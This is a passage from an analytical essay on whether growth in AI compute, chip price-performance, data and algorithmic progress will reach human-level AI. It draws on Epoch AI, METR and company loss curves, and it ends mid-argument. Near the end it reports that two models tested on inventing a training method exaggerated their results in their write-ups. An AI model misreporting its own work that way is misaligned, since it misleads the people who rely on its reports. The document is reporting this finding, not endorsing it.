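| Money tied up in chips (what remains) | about 2.4-fold |
| Training compute, since 2020 | 5-fold |

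The figure for money, 2.4, is rough because it is 5 divided by the other two figures, and the periods don't quite match. A longer run also costs money, because it keeps the chips from doing anything else. Multiplying 2.4 by 1.4 to include this gives about 3.4, close to the 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs that Epoch AI measures directly. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), an earlier study, put cost growth at 2.6-fold a year, using the prices that cloud companies charge to rent chips. On a fixed budget, a developer's computing power would have grown only 1.49-fold a year.

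Epoch AI has also estimated how much chip numbers, chip speed and the length of training runs contributed to the growth since 2018, using models that were among the ten largest of their time. Each year developers used 1.69 times as many chips as the year before, the chips were 1.41 times as fast, and the runs lasted 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, about 40 per cent of the growth came from more chips, a third from longer runs and the rest from faster chips. Developers also seem to have used a slightly larger share of their chips' rated speed each year, but only 22 models had figures for this.

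Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer that starts a very long run commits itself to the methods and chips available at the time, and a rival that waits for better ones can start later and finish first. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months stop being worthwhile, and that leading developers will reach that length around May 2027, give or take about two years. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but growth would then depend even more on spending.

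### From AlexNet to Astra

Training AlexNet in 2012 took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Astra took about two billion times as much. The time an increase of that size takes depends on what is growing and how fast:

| What grows | Growth a year | Years needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at the rate for notable models | 4.3-fold | 15 | 2027 |
| Price-performance only, older estimate | 1.35-fold | 71 | 2083 |
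| Price-performance only, newer estimate | 1.49-fold | 54 | 2066 |
| Newer price-performance, with budgets doubling every two years | 2.1-fold | 29 | 2041 |

The two-billionfold increase took 14 years. Over that time, the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew by a factor of 70 to 270. The rest of the increase, a factor of at least seven million, came from larger budgets and longer runs.

Neither estimate of price-performance reaches back to 2012, and the newer one covers only 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose just 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The plausible range for the average, 36 to 66 per cent a year, puts the wait at 42 to 69 years. A comparison over a longer period supports a rate near the middle of that range. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance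 per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which also works out at 49 per cent a year.

The calculation doesn't show that the world would have waited until 2066 without today's AI companies. Training AlexNet took about a week on two gaming cards worth roughly $1,000. Spending a thousand times as much, or $1 million, would bring the date forward by 17 years. Grace thought somebody would pay that sum for human-level hardware, and budgets would surely have risen that far once AlexNet had shown what the method could do. But price-performance also depends on spending. Nvidia designed its recent chips for customers who were buying tens of billions of dollars' worth, and without those customers it would have had less reason to improve the chips so quickly.

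### What keeps chips improving

Transistors no longer shrink at the pace Moore predicted. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Intel's chief executive as saying in 2015 that each step took closer to two and a half years than two. The post concluded that growth in processing power was running out. That conclusion was premature, at least for AI, because the average chip sold in 2025 gave 91 per cent more performance per dollar than the average one sold in 2024.

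Chips have become faster partly because they are specialised for AI. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, work that thousands of small circuits can do simultaneously. A chip built for it can devote most of its area to arithmetic. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that speed at 16-bit precision rose 36 per cent a year, and attributes this to AI-specific design, more transistors and better manufacturing.

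Using shorter numbers also makes chips faster. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so developers have moved from 32 bits per number to 16, 8 and sometimes 4. Halving the length halves the memory a model needs and lets a suitable chip do about twice as many operations a second. Epoch AI's price-performance index multiplies speed by the number of bits, so it leaves this gain out. Including a fourfold gain for the move from 32 bits to 8 would shorten the 54-year wait by three or four years. Developers can't keep halving the length for long, because a number needs at least one bit.

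Arithmetic speed is of little use if the chip is waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At 4 bits per parameter, the model occupies 500 gigabytes. The rack has to read nearly all of that from memory for each new token, which takes about 0.9 thousandths of a second, while the arithmetic for a single user takes far less. Operators therefore serve many users at once, so that they can all share each read of the model. With fairly short requests, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only when about 870 people share the rack.

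Memory capacity grew more slowly than arithmetic speed between 2010 and 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, a summary of Epoch AI's study of 47 chips. Fast links between chips partly make up for this. No single GB200 could hold the AI model Kimi K2.6, but 72 of them have more than 25 times the memory it needs and can work on it as one machine. In tests that Epoch AI used to correct its calculation, real racks reached only about 65 per cent of their rated computing speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed.

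### How much capacity the world is adding

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that new AI computing capacity is doubling about every nine months. This is the 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales mentioned earlier, and it is much slower than in 2023, when sales grew about sixfold. Growth has shown signs of slowing further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

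The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits. If a training run used 40 per cent of that speed, Colossus 2 could repeat Astra's training in about 18 days, and in nine months it could complete a run about 15 times as large. The equipment for a much bigger run therefore already exists, though its owner might have to stop using it for everything else.

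Capacity for running models has grown faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Long tasks depend heavily on memory, which is probably why the two figures differ so much. Demand may be growing faster still. The number of tokens Google processes has been rising about tenfold a year, and one estimate for all providers combined has risen at about the same rate.

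As a result, computing has not become steadily cheaper for everyone. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Those who could buy new chips got more calculation per dollar, but those renting existing chips had to outbid each other. The hardware argument assumes that anyone who waits will pay less, which may not be true in a shortage.

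### Who pays

A small group of American companies buys most of the hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts yearly capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $97 billion in 2020, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

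The big companies' capital spending has been rising about 1.7-fold a year, and the computing power each dollar buys has been rising 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give about 2.5-fold a year, which accounts almost exactly for the recent growth in capacity.

The developers of the best-known models mostly rent their computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Including the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, the share was probably still under half. The rest went to other uses, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. The leading developers can therefore increase their computing power faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total grew roughly threefold.

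### When the limits bind

Electricity supply is unlikely to stop computing power from growing before 2030. *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts if power use keeps growing at its current rate, and that the supply will support runs of around 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 would together need about 30 gigawatts. The largest data centres are now approaching one gigawatt, and companies can build one of that size in about two years. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and at that pace it would pass 10 gigawatts in 2029 or 2030.

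*AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that one site with 1 to 5 gigawatts of power could support a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or roughly 10 to 300 times Astra's compute. Epoch AI also estimates that several linked sites could support a run of up to about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Chip production sets about the same limit. The safety report concludes that by 2030 manufacturers could make enough chips for a training run 100,000 times as large as GPT-4's, while existing trends imply one 10,000 times as large. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so these runs would take about 2 × 10³⁰ and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

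The tightest bottlenecks in AI chip production are high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90 per cent of the world's output of each, but only about 12 per cent of its output of advanced logic chips, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). AI companies can get more logic chips by outbidding phone makers, but they already buy nearly all of the memory and packaging, so getting more of those requires new factories. A chip factory takes three to five years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that customers still wanted more.

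Growth in the compute used for the largest known training run may have slowed before either limit constrained it. Training Astra took about 45 times as much compute as training GPT-4 three and a half years earlier, which is only about threefold growth a year. OpenAI or a rival may have trained a larger model without disclosing enough to estimate its compute. Developers may also have preferred to use compute for running models and for smaller experiments. The 2030 projections assume that compute for the largest runs will grow faster than it is known to have grown since 2023.

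Capital looks likely to limit growth in computing power sooner. Epoch AI found that capital spending at five large companies had grown 70 per cent a year, while the cash their businesses generate had grown 23 per cent. At those rates, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reported at the end of October that it had. The shortfall was still fairly small, at about $25 billion for four cloud companies that quarter, according to CFi.CN's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026). But investors noticed, and *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reported that Meta's share price fell after otherwise strong results.

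Companies can borrow or sell shares to pay for computing power that their income doesn't cover. Five of them had raised $255 billion this way by June 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Younger companies can borrow too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in yearly revenue when it announced its plan for them.

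Most of that debt depends on a richer company's promise to cover losses. Investors lent $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which produces the chips for Google, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest protected part pays 5.75 per cent interest. The unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5 per cent, partly because those lenders are also repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. This is convincing for the next year or two, since lenders accepted some of the risk without any guarantee. But growth now depends on lenders' confidence in future revenue, which can disappear quickly.

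Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, their share can't grow much further, so their compute can grow only about as fast as the total. To keep compute growing fourfold a year while price-performance rises 1.49-fold, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year. A trillion dollars in 2027 would become $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of today's US economy. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI itself greatly speeds up the economy. Financial analysts' consensus forecast, as reported by Vanguard, is that spending will reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stay near that level until 2030. The capacity that companies add each year would still grow, but only 1.49-fold a year, as chips improved, instead of 2.5-fold.

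Data is the limit whose timing is hardest to predict. *AI Sovereignty* cites an Epoch AI estimate that text, images, audio and video together could supply between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The low figure is about 64 times Astra's compute. Developers would reach it in 2029 if training compute grew fivefold a year, or in 2030 if it grew threefold. At the high figure, data would not limit training until well into the 2030s. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much a model can learn from video and other non-text data. Much of the data is also of poor quality.

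### Whether growth ends too soon

Exponential growth always ends eventually. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* compares AI to bacteria, which multiply until they reach the side of the dish, and predicts that progress will flatten into an S-shaped curve near the level of existing human knowledge. One commenter agreed about the shape but expected the curve to level off far above human ability. He pointed out that neurons are slow and that a human brain has to fit through the birth canal, while computers face neither restriction. Knowing that growth must end doesn't settle this disagreement, because the curve could level off at any height, and the hardware argument only requires computing power to reach the amount needed for human-level AI.

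Physics allows much more growth in computing power, but not at the present rate for long. Training compute has doubled about four times as fast as transistor counts did under Moore's law, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026). The paper's most optimistic projection to 2035 is at or near the limit that thermodynamics sets for ordinary computing at room temperature.

Forecasters have predicted the end of this growth before. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI projects had been doubling every 3.5 months. Ryan Carey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that the growth came mostly from higher spending, which even the richest companies could not keep up for more than a few years. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, accepted this but asked whether compute would pass the brain's level before then. It used Kurzweil's figure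 of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain, which makes 18 years of human thinking about 10²⁵ FLOP, and predicted a project of that size within five years even if growth slowed. Growth did slow, as Carey expected, from more than tenfold a year to around fivefold, but GPT-4 still passed 10²⁵ FLOP within four years of the post.

Whether growth now ends too soon depends on the target. Astra has already used nearly a thousand times the 10²⁴ FLOP of Cotra's human-lifetime anchor. Her brain-sized networks needed 10³⁰ FLOP with a short horizon and 10³³ with a medium one, using the methods of 2020. Starting from Astra, training runs would reach those levels in these years:

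| Growth in training compute a year | 10³⁰ FLOP | 10³³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold, the trend since 2020 | 2031 | 2035 |
| 3-fold, from GPT-4 to Astra | 2033 | 2039 |
| 1.49-fold, price-performance alone | 2044 | 2061 |

The power and chips estimated to be available in 2030 would allow about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, just above the lower target and far below the higher one. If spending stopped growing now, the lower target would be delayed by 13 years and the higher one by 26, assuming chips kept improving at their recent rate without the extra money. These dates all assume the methods of 2020, and better methods would make them earlier.

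## Whether more computing is enough without better algorithms and data

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, is the best-known case for the fourth premise, that someone will find the programs once the hardware is affordable. Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, looked back over seventy years of AI research and argued that general methods that could use ever more computation won in the long run. Researchers kept trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped for a while, then progress stalled, and the breakthrough came from people who relied on more computing.

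Sutton gave four examples. Deep Blue won at chess by searching enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how strong players think. Search succeeded at Go twenty years later, in programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from images replaced hand-written edge detectors, the kind of program Moravec had used to estimate the brain's computing power.

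Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and co-founded Anthropic, gave a talk in 2025 on progress in language models. According to the notes in *Scaling Laws and the Road to Human-Level AI*, he argued that their performance improves predictably with more compute and data in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so progress does not depend on researchers' intelligence alone.

A direct test of this claim is to keep the methods fixed and change only the compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this with two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes that its developer trained in much the same way. The researchers compared each model's training compute with its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human,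 that the model completes half the time. On logarithmic scales the relation was nearly a straight line across about four powers of ten, with a similar slope in both families. It flattened a little at the top, and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. Still, models trained with more compute reliably completed longer tasks without any new ideas.

However, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within days that people had designed the structure of the image-recognition networks Sutton praised, and had built into it the fact that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. Sutton explained which kind of program wins once the computing is available, but not how long people take to find that program, and the fourth premise depends on how long that takes.

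### How fast methods improve

Researchers can approach the question by measuring how much compute better methods save. To do this, they need to know each model's training compute, capability and release date. The data are limited because companies often keep training compute secret and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years.

Epoch AI describes two ways to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. In the simpler one, a researcher picks a level of capability and tracks the least compute any model needed to reach it each year. If a score took 10²⁴ FLOP one year and 10²³ the next, the compute needed fell tenfold. With only a handful of models at each level, this method can give absurd answers, such as 30,000-fold a year. The other method fits a statistical model of compute, date and capability to many AI models at once. It uses the data better, but its results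 depend on how the researcher assumes those three variables are related.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used the second approach. It placed 179 models on a single capability scale and found that the compute needed to reach a given point fell about sixfold a year. Estimates of this kind usually assume that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which is false. Whitfill argued that correcting this assumption could make the estimated rate in one earlier study as much as nine times slower.

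In the studies Epoch AI collected, estimates of the yearly gain in pretraining range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. None fully captures post-training, for which there is little public data. Some of the measured gain may also come from developers tuning their models to benchmarks. As a check, Epoch AI compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI trained years later with about the same compute. The newer model does far better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

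Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic progress, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Even twofold is well above the 30 per cent a year that Cotra assumed.

Small differences in a yearly rate become very large over time. Cotra's middle anchor, a brain-sized network, needed 10³³ FLOP with the methods of 2020. If efficiency has improved at a constant rate since then, the same training would now need:

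| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed with 2026 methods (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 17,000 times as much |
| 6-fold | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 23 times as much |
| 10-fold | 10²⁷ | about the same |
| 50-fold | 6.4 × 10²² | 1/15,000 as much |

The largest known training run may fall short of the computing needed for human-level AI by a factor of 17,000 or exceed it by a factor of 15,000. The growth of computing power is far less uncertain, so a forecast of human-level AI from hardware trends depends mostly on the estimate of how much computing is needed.

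### How much of the gain comes from data

Epoch AI doubts that new algorithms alone could make models ten times as efficient every year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not very different. Better training data could explain much of the gap in efficiency.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effects of better algorithms and better data separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. They trained small models using combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvement in data made training 12 times as efficient, and improvement in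 recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is a factor of about 44, and data accounts for roughly two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

The 2019 training data held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and voted for. By 2025, researchers were starting from copies of the whole public web and training a separate program to pick out the text that would improve a model most.

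A factor of 44 in six years is about 1.9-fold a year, much less than the other estimates, partly because Patel and Han measured only pretraining, using public methods at a small scale. They warn that a small model has little room to store its training data, so it benefits more from careful data selection than a large one does. They also think their comparison undervalues work on model design, because much of that work made large training runs possible, and a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot detect that benefit. Without such work, a run on thousands of chips may become unstable or run out of memory.

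None of the five premises of the hardware argument is about data. People wrote most of the text on the web, and cheaper chips don't produce more of it. However, developers can turn compute into data by having one model write training text for another. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, called its teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability and took 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. This saves compute for anyone who already has the teacher, but someone had to train the teacher first. Part of what counts as progress in data therefore comes from compute used earlier, and nobody has measured how much.

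### Inventions that pay off only at scale

Compute may also account for part of the progress in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. A transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones, and in training it processes a whole passage at once.

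They trained both designs at a range of budgets and asked how much more compute the LSTM needed to reach the same loss. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A curve through those two points is

advantage ≈ 6.3 × (C / 10¹⁵)^0.42

where C is the transformer's training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.6, so a single figure for how much the transformer improved on the LSTM is meaningless unless it comes with a scale.

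At 10²³ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-3, this simple curve gives an advantage of about 14,000-fold. Extrapolating the paper's full results gives more than 20,000-fold, an average of 2.23-fold a year. Most of that gain comes from the switch to the transformer and the discovery in 2022 that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. The other innovations tested added little, and their benefit did not grow with scale.

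The extrapolation assumes that both designs keep following the same trends up to 100,000 times the compute of the largest experiments, which stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, or under 10¹⁷ for the LSTM. Nobody has trained an LSTM at 10²³ FLOP to check. If the transformer's advantage had stopped growing at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would be about 110-fold. The experiments also leave out gains from better data and post-training. They are good evidence that the advantage grows with scale, but they only weakly indicate how large it is in today's models.

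If the figure of 20,000 is roughly right, an LSTM would need about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice what Astra used, to match a modern transformer trained with GPT-3's budget. If the price-performance of chips kept improving at its recent rate, it would take 25 years to make up the difference. A world with today's computing power but only the algorithms of 2016 would have much weaker AI than today's.

The same result also supports the other side. The transformer was public after 2017, and larger models benefited more from it. Studies that found rapid algorithmic progress in those years may have measured rapid growth in the compute applied to an existing invention. The transformer is therefore both an essential idea and an example of what Sutton described, a general method that improves with scale.

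*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) found a similar split. Adding three well-known improvements to a small version of GPT-2 cut the compute it needed by a factor of 3.5, and these improvements work at any scale. The paper puts the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold, but only in large models.

His example is multi-query attention, a technique that reduces the memory a transformer needs. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models with memory to spare, where it seemed to offer little. It became important once models grew. This supports the fourth premise, because more hardware made a neglected idea worth using, though someone had already come up with the idea.

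Better techniques can also replace a lot of hardware. DeepSeek, which US export controls had cut off from the best chips, trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. Josephson points out that the techniques that helped DeepSeek most work best in large models, so a developer with very little compute would have gained less from them.

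### The loss curves of 2026

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In December Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's curve. Outsiders had never had these figures from either company, and both scientists released them while discussing common limits on AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stressed that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

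The omission matters a great deal. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists these examples, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but better post-training raised o3's score 22 points above GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5, which had a larger pretraining run, predicts text better than either but scores 10 points above GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses (a measure of prediction error), while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Losses can be compared only within a company, because each company measures them on its own code.

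The 22 to 10 comparison does not separate ideas from compute, because reinforcement learning uses compute too. The model has to attempt each problem many times before training can reward the approaches that worked, and this takes a lot of calculation. A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that compute for this stage had been rapidly catching up with pretraining compute, and had nearly matched it by the time of xAI's Grok 4. If so, part of the gain came from using compute in a new way, and that part would be a one-off, because once the two stages are level they can grow only as fast as total compute.

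Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks this is probably why AI has improved faster since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when the best score on its index began rising 90 per cent faster. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI notes that longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate. One benchmark, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning had not prepared models for those conditions. The new methods therefore seem to have helped most with the kinds of work developers trained models to do.

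Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was barely better at predicting text than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning.

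The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on, all from its own code. It also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the average loss per token would rise even if the model were no worse. That could hide some progress before 2026 and exaggerate the contrast between the two slopes, but it can't easily explain why loss fell so fast afterwards. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact, and he seems right, though the figure of seven is less reliable than the direction of the change.

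Even a real break in the trend would not show whether compute or ideas caused it. A forum writer, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its data centres kept growing. On this account, when OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power within months, and the combined effect would look like a sudden acceleration.

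The capability indices show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while a benchmark may let it write thousands of tokens before it answers.

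The strongest evidence against the view that computing power alone explains AI progress came from Kaplan, who wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the best in the world when they appeared. Models far more capable than GPT-4 therefore needed less than five times its 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and reaching the frontier did not require a training run as large as Astra's.

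Kaplan's earlier emphasis on scaling laws is compatible with his later statement. A scaling law describes the effect of more compute when the method stays the same, while his later statement concerns whether compute or the method has changed more. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The compute figure for a finished model covers only the run that produced it and excludes earlier failed attempts and small-scale tests.

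### Whether algorithmic progress follows compute

Researchers have to train models to test a training method, which takes computing power. If more compute for experiments leads to better algorithms, then growth in computing power (the second premise) helps researchers find the programs (the fourth). This defends the hardware argument better than the claim that the programs are easy to find.

Whitfill and colleagues turned it into a model. Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms, C the compute for training and E the compute for experiments. The time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, and efficiency improves according to

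dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If E grows exponentially, A eventually does too, at λ/β times the rate of E. If that ratio is 1 and compute for both training and experiments grows fourfold a year, algorithms also improve fourfold a year, and effective compute grows 16-fold. If growth in compute slows to twofold a year, algorithmic improvement also slows to twofold, and effective compute grows only fourfold.

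This dependence helps the hardware argument while compute is growing fast, but makes it more fragile when growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years.

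These dates depend on the assumption that only experimental compute limits new ideas. The model leaves out researchers, which Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge is contestable. In an appendix they add researchers and get the same equation, provided that the number of researchers grows in step with compute. Researchers, compute and investment all grew at the same time, so we can't tell from the history which of them produced the ideas. The paper's test on Llama and Qwen doesn't help answer this question, because it held the algorithms fixed.

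The model also assumes that the time horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI found that this growth sped up by about 40 per cent in October 2024. Something besides steady growth in compute, such as the arrival of reasoning models, may have contributed to the change.

### Whether compute can buy the research

For most of AI's history, computing power and researchers were separate inputs, and Moravec and Hanson treated them that way in their exchange. A funder could buy faster machines, but people had to work out what to run on them. By late 2026, developers could use computing power to do some of that work. If that works well enough, whether "someone will find the programs" will depend on paying for enough computing.

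OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports that the company's typical researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices. Over a working year of 250 days, that comes to $600,000, comparable to the cost of hiring another skilled person. OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, double the March figure. Their success rate ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

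Inventing a method is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups exaggerated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. This suggests that in 2026 more compute could provide competent research assistance more readily than new ideas.

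But assistance may be enough for much of the progress that matters. Patel and Han report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different selections of text and keeping whichever worked best. If data supplied most of the gain in pretraining efficiency, automated researchers could speed up progress even without much originality.

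The most detailed look inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

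Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also depends on which developers' models are included. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but when METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was 1.4 times.

The speed-up may have a cause other than AI assistance with research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024 and now covers METR's findings, points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. That speed-up came with reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's came about a year later and looks much the same. If AI assistance had caused a further acceleration, some company should have been improving four times as fast as the old trend, but none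 was. This is a serious challenge to METR's figure of 80 per cent, though the public data are sparse.

Another objection concerns compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

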